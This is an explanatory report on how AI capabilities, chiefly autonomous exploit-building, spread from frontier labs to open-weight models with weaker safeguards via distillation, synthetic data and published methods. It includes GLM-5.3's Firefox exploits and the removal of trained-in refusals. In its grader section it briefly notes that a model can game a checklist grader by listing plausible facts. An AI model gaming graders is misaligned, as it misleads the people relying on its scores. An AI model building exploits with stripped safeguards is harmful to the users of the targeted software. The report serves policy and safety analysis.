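# How AI capabilities spread from frontier labs to less safeguarded models

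## What it means for a capability to spread to a weaker safety regime

An AI capability diffuses when a task that one or two models can do becomes one that many models, from many developers, can do. A handful of companies train the most capable models and add safeguards against harmful use. Other developers usually reach similar results some months later, often with fewer safeguards or with ones that a user can remove. A leading company's safeguards protect the public less once a comparable model is available without them.

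Hacking is a recent case. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them (exploits) without human help. Anthropic limited access to defenders it trusted. Alongside the model, it announced Project Glasswing, a program with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others to secure critical software (Anthropic, 2026). On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, and later that month it published the model's parameters for anyone to download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also builds complete exploits on its own and lacks meaningful safeguards.

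An outside test supports the claim about capability. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It did this for all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, but the whole Firefox project, including preparatory experiments, cost more than $100,000. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed.

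Anthropic had already run a related test on Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave the model 18 Firefox fixes and obtained eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. They tested the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, whereas Ament and colleagues attacked the whole browser, so the two results show the same kind of ability but can't be used to rank the models. There is little public evidence of harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it.

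### Capabilities, safeguards and safety regimes

A capability is a kind of task that a model can carry out to a stated standard. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes capabilities from performance, which is measured directly, for example by a model's error in predicting the next word of a text. Performance improves smoothly as training grows, while capabilities, such as solving a programming problem, may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

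The definition has to include a standard for when a capability has spread, because two models can perform equally well on one task and very differently on a related one. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and Anthropic's later model Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3 had more trouble with longer attacks, completing at least once only three of the thirteen multi-stage simulations set by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. These results suggest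 that the ability to find flaws has spread almost completely and the ability to exploit them only in part.

A safeguard is a measure against harmful use. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or they can put safeguards around it, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring, bans, and limits on who may sign up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the model. Trained-in refusals remain in the published copy, but a user who has the model's parameters can often reverse that training easily. Anthropic's own tests show that a model's capabilities are separate from its safeguards. When Xiao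 and colleagues switched off the safeguards on some of the models that Anthropic sells to the public, several of them could build exploits.

A safety regime is everything that constrains a model in use: its safeguards, the developer's internal rules, outside testing, and the law. A model can move from one regime to another without being changed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that for two weeks after GLM-5.3 was announced, only selected security partners could use it while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its controls. The company then released the parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the standing rule at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Outside review can also be uneven. According to The Next Web's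 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models reportedly does not extend to open ones.

Whether one safety regime is weaker than another depends on the particular harm. A model may have poor protection against one misuse and decent protection against another. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, permitted help with building exploits, though the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models of its type.

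A frontier lab is a developer whose models are among the most capable at a given time, and a follower is a developer whose models reach a capability level after a frontier lab has reached it. These positions can change, and a company can be a follower in one field and a leader in another. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use it only through an interface the owner controls. According to AISI, open weights benefit users by letting them keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on a version that no provider can withdraw. Followers don't have to publish their weights, and frontier labs sometimes do. But much of the measurement compares closed leaders with open followers, and recent estimates by AISI and in Epoch AI's *Open-weight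 models* put the followers roughly four to seven months behind.

### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and another developer's work can enter at any of them.

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict each next word or word fragment, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot of language and facts but does not reliably follow instructions.

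Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Developers use it to add mathematics, computer code, long documents or material written by other models. The term is loosely defined, and some developers count it as part of pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning uses example requests paired with good answers. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce those answers, word by word. Models commonly learn at this stage to follow instructions, lay out their work in a certain form, and refuse requests.

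In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires no example answers. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain in the late stages of training. Xu's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved through more post-training. Axios adds that Z.ai had the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, which amounts to reinforcement learning. None of this requires copying from Anthropic. Since a follower can develop a capability through its own work, timing alone is not enough to show how a developer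 acquired one.

### Four channels between developers

A secondary training pipeline is a training process that takes another developer's outputs, derived data or published methods as input. It can transfer capabilities through four channels.

Distillation is training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A follower typically does this by collecting a frontier model's answers and using them for supervised fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, graded or rewritten. It can enter at every stage of training, often after passing through several developers who no longer know which model produced it. Reasoning traces are the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. A follower can fine-tune on them to teach its own model the intermediate steps as well as the result. Published methods are the training recipes in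 papers, technical reports and released code. They change how a follower trains, at any stage, even if it never uses another model's output.

The four channels overlap. A teacher's answers become synthetic data when a follower trains on them, and a student that learns from reasoning traces is undergoing distillation. Separating the channels is still useful because a lab can hide its reasoning traces while selling its answers, and can stop publishing papers without doing either. All four supply data and know-how, but a follower still has to find the chips and the engineers.

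Someone who steals a model's weights gets its full capabilities without having to train anything. The stolen model keeps its trained refusals until the thief removes them, but it immediately loses the safeguards that the lab ran outside the model.

A customer who pays to use a closed model over the internet ordinarily benefits from its capabilities without spreading them. The model remains within the lab's safety regime, where the lab can screen requests, close the account or withdraw the model. Paid use spreads capabilities only when the customer trains another model on the closed model's answers.

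### Borderline cases

Suppose a frontier lab distills its large model into a small, cheap one by training the small model on the large model's answers, then sells both behind the same classifiers, monitoring and account rules. The capability now exists in a second model, but it has not spread to a weaker safety regime, because nobody can use the small model for anything the lab's safeguards would have prevented with the large one. The capability would spread to a weaker regime if the lab monitored the small model less closely or published its weights.

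A capability also spreads to a weaker safety regime when a frontier lab publishes the weights of its own best model, because the lab loses control over access on the day of publication. Pilz and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible proliferation, in contrast to access through a product, which the developer can continue to moderate. This kind of spread involves no follower, secondary training pipeline or delay, and none of the four channels.

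GLM-5.3 went through a similar step. Z.ai had trained the model to this capability by mid-August but restricted access to it. The decision to publish the model about two weeks later put it beyond Z.ai's control. A policy aimed at training pipelines would not have affected that decision, nor would a rule about publication have stopped Z.ai from reaching the capability.

### Earlier research on diffusion

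In 2022 Ben Cottier wrote Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which presents case studies of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight similar models. Cottier used "diffusion" to mean the spread of artifacts (trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights) and studied four mechanisms. In open publication, the makers release the artifact or permit its release. In replication, another group trains a model of identical design from scratch and comes within 2% of the original's benchmark results. In incremental research, a group makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same idea independently.

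DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months. Meta replicated GPT-3 after 23 months with OPT-175B, which was also the first equally good model whose weights outside researchers could obtain. Cottier estimated that computing for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips explained part of the drop, and Cottier also credited published insights and open-source software. Computing power was the main obstacle for followers, and expertise was second. Data and algorithmic ideas were not serious bottlenecks, in part because most of the ideas were already public. Later similar models included GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University built with Zhipu AI, the company that later released GLM-5.3.

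Cottier also described a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of datasets, tools, smaller models and details about methods speeds up the spread of the model they help build. This closely resembles the channel of published methods. The four mechanisms do not include training on a rival's outputs, which governments have since begun to dispute. Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered up to then.

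A year later, Pilz and colleagues described the economics with a simple model. A developer spends an amount *i* on training. Hardware converts the money into h(*i*) computing operations, and algorithms convert those operations into performance, so that *p* = a(h(*i*)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The spending needed for a fixed performance therefore falls, which lets more developers reach it. They call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys higher performance, which helps the largest spenders as well. They call this the performance effect.

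Their figures for image recognition show how quickly costs can fall. Computing operations per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing required about every nine months. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year, or some 160-fold over four years. The actual price of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

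The model implies that capabilities spread even while the leaders stay ahead, and that dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend most. The exception is tasks with a performance ceiling, where leaders lose their advantage. For example, once the best AI models are close to perfect at reading handwritten digits, further spending improves them almost not at all, and everyone else catches up.

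The basic model assumes that all developers benefit equally from efficiency gains and have enough training data. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs gets some of its data from the leader, so it may reach a given capability level sooner than falling costs alone would allow. Governments and companies can prepare defenses in the time between when a leader discovers a harmful capability and when malicious or careless users get it. Pilz and colleagues argued that the success of those defenses depends on how long that time is.

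## Training a model on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Companies first used it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a developer behind the frontier can also use it to start from skills that a frontier lab paid to develop. The result depends partly on whether that developer can see the teacher's probabilities or only its text, and whether it can have the teacher score the student's writing.

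### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to reproduce all the probabilities a larger network assigned. Their networks classified images and sounds, but a language model does the same kind of classification when it chooses its next token.

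The probability of option *i*, whose logit is zᵢ, is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so that the small ones have more influence on training. The developer runs each example through both models at the same raised temperature and compares the teacher's probabilities *p* with the student's probabilities *q*. The measure is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is lowest when the two match. If the developer also knows the correct answer *y*, the full loss is

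L = (1 − w) · T² · H(p, q at temperature T) + w · H(y, q at temperature 1)

Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly low weight *w* on the correct answer. The factor T² is there because the training signal from the teacher's probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/T² as the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a text so far reads "She poured the tea into a" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher gives "cup" a probability of 0.7, "mug" 0.2 and "glass" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student is from the teacher:

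0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The KL divergence between the two models would be zero if they agreed. It equals the cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so training the student to lower one also lowers the other. At temperature 1, a small training step raises the student's logit for "cup" in proportion to 0.2, the amount by which the student's probability falls below the teacher's, and lowers the logits for the other two words in proportion to 0.1 each. At temperature 2, the teacher's probabilities would be about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which gives the less likely words more weight.

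The small probabilities are useful because they show which options the teacher treats as similar. Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller student network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, they removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test images. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

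### Fine-tuning on sampled text

A follower that rents a closed model over the internet usually receives only text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that this rules out distillation in Hinton's sense, which requires the model's probabilities. The follower instead fine-tunes its own model on the answers, as if people had written them.

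In the tea example, about seven in ten of the teacher's answers contain "cup". Each time, the training step raises the logit for "cup" in proportion to 0.5 and lowers those for "mug" and "glass" in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2, as though the teacher had given both words zero probability. When the answer contains "glass", the step raises "glass" by 0.8 and lowers "cup" by 0.5. Over many samples, the steps average +0.2 for "cup", −0.1 for "mug" and −0.1 for "glass", which is the adjustment the follower would get in one step from the full probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, states the general result that sampled text leads to the same training objective as the full probabilities.

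Training on sampled answers instead of the teacher's probabilities mainly makes learning less efficient, especially for answers the teacher rarely gives. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. A student trained on the probabilities learns this from one example, while a student trained only on sampled answers would need about a million samples for the same image to get a 3 once.

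The follower also can't see the teacher's internal activations, and often can't see its full reasoning traces, which labs hide because the intermediate steps are valuable training material. Some labs show summaries instead, but *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can learn something even from these.

A developer with access to the teacher's weights can train on more than the teacher's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier labs founded, says that authorized distillation, within a company or from an openly licensed model, can use the teacher's probabilities or internal activations. Once a developer behind the frontier publishes a model's weights, every other developer can use these more efficient methods on it. That model can therefore be a more informative teacher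 than a stronger closed one.

### The cost of a million examples

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says a fine-tuning dataset usually has around a million prompts. An Interconnects estimate of how much text Chinese developers obtained from Anthropic's models assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, a million exchanges contain 10 to 25 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, falls within that range, at about 20 billion.

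The dataset costs 10,000 to 25,000 times what the teacher's owner charges per million tokens. Prices vary between models and change often. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the dataset costs $100,000 to $250,000, and at $50 it costs $500,000 to $1.25 million. If the follower discards weak answers and keeps only one in four, a dataset of the same size costs four times as much.

A developer that runs its own teacher model can pay much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which would cost $10,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The data included about 800,000 examples, so each cost a little over a cent.

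Neither figure includes the cost of choosing the prompts (which Lambert says is now often the hardest part), filtering the answers, or training the student. But even the higher estimates are small next to the cost of developing a frontier model, so a well-funded company could probably afford to collect a dataset of this size.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model that trains only on the teacher's text learns to continue text that the teacher would write. When the student later writes on its own and makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it must continue from a point that its training never covered, which leads to more mistakes. Researchers call this problem exposure bias, and it gets worse as the text gets longer.

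*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by having the student write the text it trains on. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token at every position in the answer. The developer adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeats the process with the improved student. The method is called "on-policy" because the student trains on its own answers. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarization as with earlier distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

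Thinking Machines Lab uses a simple version that gives each token the student writes a score of ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability). In the tea example, "cup" would score +0.34, "mug" −0.41 and "glass" −0.69. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely. The average score over what the student writes is −0.092, which is the KL divergence with the two models' roles exchanged and the sign reversed. This reverse KL divergence favors a student that concentrates on tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. The ordinary (forward) version requires the student to cover everything the teacher might write. A small student may be unable to do this and may give too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

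The scores also show where an answer went wrong, while ordinary reinforcement learning would show only that it was wrong. In one of the company's examples, the small student had to work out how many ice cubes would remain in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher's scores penalized the words that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the final number, which was predictable from the words before it.

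This feedback can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites results for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. A student trained on a teacher's text solved 55.0% of the 2024 problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that training on more of the teacher's text would have required about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computing, but it extrapolated from a trend rather than running the longer training. These computing figures exclude training the teacher.

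On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. A customer who receives only text can ask a rented model to grade an answer, but gets back an overall judgment, not a score for every token. In practice, the method is therefore limited to developers who hold the teacher's weights. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how such developers use it to compress large models, merge several specialists into one, and restore skills that later training has erased.

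### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early results with sampled text seemed to show that anyone could copy a leading model cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by fine-tuning open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using between 300,000 and 150 million tokens. For broad imitation they collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, and for narrow imitation they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

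About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the broad copies did no better than the models they started from on any of the benchmarks tested for knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 points to 15 after broad imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31.

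The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training data did so 81% of the time. Two answers from ChatGPT itself agreed 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The copies sounded confident and well organized, and raters without the time or expertise to check their answers missed the errors.

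Narrow imitation worked much better. The 6,000 targeted examples raised the same 13-billion-parameter model from 20 points to 27, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. Starting with a larger model also improved results, but increasing the amount of broad imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that light fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They tried only supervised fine-tuning and fairly simple ways of collecting data.

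### DeepSeek's comparison in 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. The company relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train R1, then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. The smaller models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on them.

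DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million attempts in total. The table compares the resulting model with the student that started from the same base model. Each figure is the average percentage of problems a model solved in a single attempt.

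| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student scored higher on every test, with a lead of 25.6 points on AIME. It also came within about 9 points of its teacher, R1, on every test, although R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve a small model, but that advancing further might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

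A smaller experiment supports the first conclusion. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports that a model distilled on fewer than 920 examples reasoned better than both the base model and models given only reinforcement learning. The distilled model's answers contained many more connecting words and showed more flexible reasoning.

Other researchers have since obtained the opposite ranking. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a distilled model did worse than one that another group had trained by reinforcement learning from the same Qwen2.5 32B base. The same was true of models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The two sets of experiments used different data and reinforcement learning recipes, and DeepSeek tested only one recipe at the 32B size. The safer conclusion is therefore that R1's outputs gave a small model a large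 and cheap improvement, not that distillation beats reinforcement learning in general. A follower can also use both methods. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning would substantially improve its distilled models, but left that step to others.

### Why the experiments point in different directions

Gudibande and colleagues found that student models gained little general ability, while DeepSeek found that they gained a lot of reasoning ability. The two groups tested different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

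DeepSeek's examples included R1's reasoning traces, which show how to reach an answer, while most ChatGPT answers in 2023 gave only the result and some explanation. A student model can apply a method of checking and correcting its work to new problems, but a fact about one person or place does not help it answer a question about another.

DeepSeek also chose tests that matched its training data. It reported its student models' scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming, but not of factual recall. In that respect, its experiment resembles the narrow imitation of 2023, which also succeeded.

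The amounts of data differed too. Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset had 150 million tokens. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would exceed that if they averaged 200 tokens each, and R1 used nearly 8,800 tokens on a typical contest problem. DeepSeek's students also started from base models about two years newer, and two of the smallest started from Qwen models specialized for mathematics.

Finally, Gudibande and colleagues asked how close a student came to its teacher, whereas DeepSeek mainly asked whether a student beat a model trained another way. A distilled model can beat that other model and still fall short of its teacher, as DeepSeek's did.

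Training on any other model's text can damage a model's abilities, which is a further reason for the losses that Gudibande and colleagues attributed to a mismatch between chatty training data and the benchmarks. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show traits such as concern for animal welfare. They trained one version on responses rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and another on responses rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B itself. The second version kept more of its ability to answer graduate-level science questions but acquired the trait less strongly. A follow-up with a stronger teacher did not remove the damage.

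*why does off model sft degrade capabilities* reports a similar pattern across several pairs of teachers and students. Its fitted relationship predicts a substantial loss of capability even when the teacher and student are equally capable. A follower therefore needs a teacher whose text suits its own model, which is often not the strongest one. Lambert writes that the teams behind two fully open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often worked better.

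### What limits a student

The student's base model sets the most basic limit on what it can learn from a teacher. After training on the same 800,000 examples, DeepSeek's Qwen students scored 28.9% on AIME with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports a test in which the teacher called a model 3 to 85 times per problem and combined the results. A student with 4 billion parameters overtook this teacher, but one with 1.7 billion stayed below it even when the researchers changed the data mix, the length of training or the number of parameters they trained. The teacher almost always improved as it made more calls, but the smaller student showed no clear trend.

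A better teacher does not reliably help when the student can't learn the task. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares students of a 14-billion-parameter teacher with students of a 72-billion-parameter one. On some logic tasks, neither teacher had a consistent advantage, and in some cases a student did worse after distillation than before. A developer with weak base models can't rely on buying better answers to make up for them. It needs either the chips and expertise to pretrain a capable model or a capable open-weight model from another developer.

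The prompts also limit the student, which learns mostly what the follower thought to ask about. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), fine-tuning improved performance on the kinds of tasks covered by the training data but had little effect on others, and it did not supply facts that the base model lacked. This makes it hard to copy a whole frontier model, but a follower that wants one skill needs far fewer examples. A student can therefore come close to its teacher in one field while remaining well behind in most others.

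Skills that take long practice are the hardest to pass on through text. For example, breaking into a computer system may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on how the system responded to the last. A recording of a successful attack shows one path. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a student that takes a wrong turn soon faces situations that are rare or absent in any fixed collection of the teacher's work. Having the teacher score the student's own attempts covers more of those situations, but the same post reports that the usual token-by-token scoring is brittle on long tasks. Scoring also can't teach a step that the student never tries. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains its students on the teacher's text first, so that they at least sometimes produce the right tokens.

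For such skills, followers rely on reinforcement learning. Interconnects notes that generating the student's attempts takes most of the compute and that another model's text can't replace those attempts. A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, which itself distills from other models, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterward. Z.ai's cyber training of GLM-5.3 took place in this later stage.

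A teacher's answers are most useful when a follower enters a field where it has almost no ability, because reinforcement learning cannot reward a model that never succeeds. Lambert cites CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune its own model on them until that model solves some problems. The follower would then have to generate and filter more data, build practice environments, and run extensive reinforcement learning.

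## Synthetic data that passes through several developers

Distillation produces a lot of synthetic data, but a developer can also train on model-written text without trying to imitate the model that wrote it. The Allen Institute for AI did this with its open model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made the model worse. But when the developers trained Olmo 3 to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers to those of the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, the larger version's score on AIME 2024 rose from 73.5% to 76.0%.

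Anyone who has a synthetic dataset can copy, translate or filter it, or mix it with other data, even after a lab has closed the account that collected it or retired the model that generated it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents that describe training on American models' output. In the article, a former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

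### Instructions and answers

The most direct use of synthetic data is in supervised fine-tuning, where a model writes the answers and sometimes the questions. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to learn what makes such a dataset effective. Their final dataset, OpenThoughts 3, has 1.2 million examples, mostly in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated the coding questions by difficulty. GPT-4.1 mini answered the mathematics and science questions, and the team kept the questions with the longest answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B then answered each remaining question 16 times, including its full reasoning.

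QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored 23 points higher on one science benchmark. Trying to filter out bad answers did not significantly improve results. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the full dataset solved 53% of the AIME 2025 problems, while DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size solved 38%.

The Reuters review describes datasets for other skills. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for several AI agents working together on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such work.

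### Rewritten web text

In pretraining and mid-training, developers use models to rewrite existing pages. The facts come from the original page, and the model adds explanations, intermediate steps or a more useful format. For Olmo 3, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. Sources labeled synthetic supplied about 58% of the 100 billion tokens in the mid-training mix, although the label also covers some older data that template-based programs assembled from benchmarks.

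The developers tested many of these sources in short training runs, typically on half new data and half ordinary web text. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 points compared with web text alone, but slightly lowered mathematics scores. After a run with the rewritten mathematics pages, the model scored 18.5 points higher on the MATH benchmark than before the run.

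A similar mathematics dataset already existed, but it was generated with Meta's Llama models and had a license with restrictions, so the Olmo 3 team repeated the recipe with Qwen3. The original dataset had raised the MATH score by 16.0 points with less text, so switching models did no obvious harm. In a test with 5 billion tokens, the team's recreation of a code dataset raised the score on a programming benchmark by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

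### Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning

Models can also write the problems that a student practices on and the programs that check its work. For one set of Python problems, the Olmo 3 team had GPT-4.1 write test cases and kept only the answers that passed them. The team used these answers for fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the same kind of test can supply the reward. The student then has to find its own solutions, so it can become better at the task than the model that wrote the problems and tests, as long as the tests are sound.

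When no program can check an answer, a strong model can grade it. For open-ended conversation, a judge model scored each of Olmo 3's answers between 0 and 1. Thinking Machines used two automated graders to train its model Inkling. One compared each answer with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A model can exploit this kind of grader by listing many plausible facts. The other grader searched the web and penalized claims that the search did not support.

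A grader passes on a standard of quality, but usually as one number per answer, which conveys much less than a written solution. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs gain much from using the strongest American models as graders, because grading during reinforcement learning is messy and those models cost too much to use at that scale. Lambert thinks other models' text matters mainly in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning.

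### Where a dataset comes from

One dataset in the Reuters review combined output from two OpenAI models. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, collected solutions to difficult mathematics problems from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 that contained reflection and self-correction, used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese, and assembled 10,750 examples in the two languages. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on this dataset. Although the examples covered only mathematics, the model's score on a set of general requests rose from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a Chinese test of factual accuracy and from 92.0 to 86.5 on one of three safety tests.

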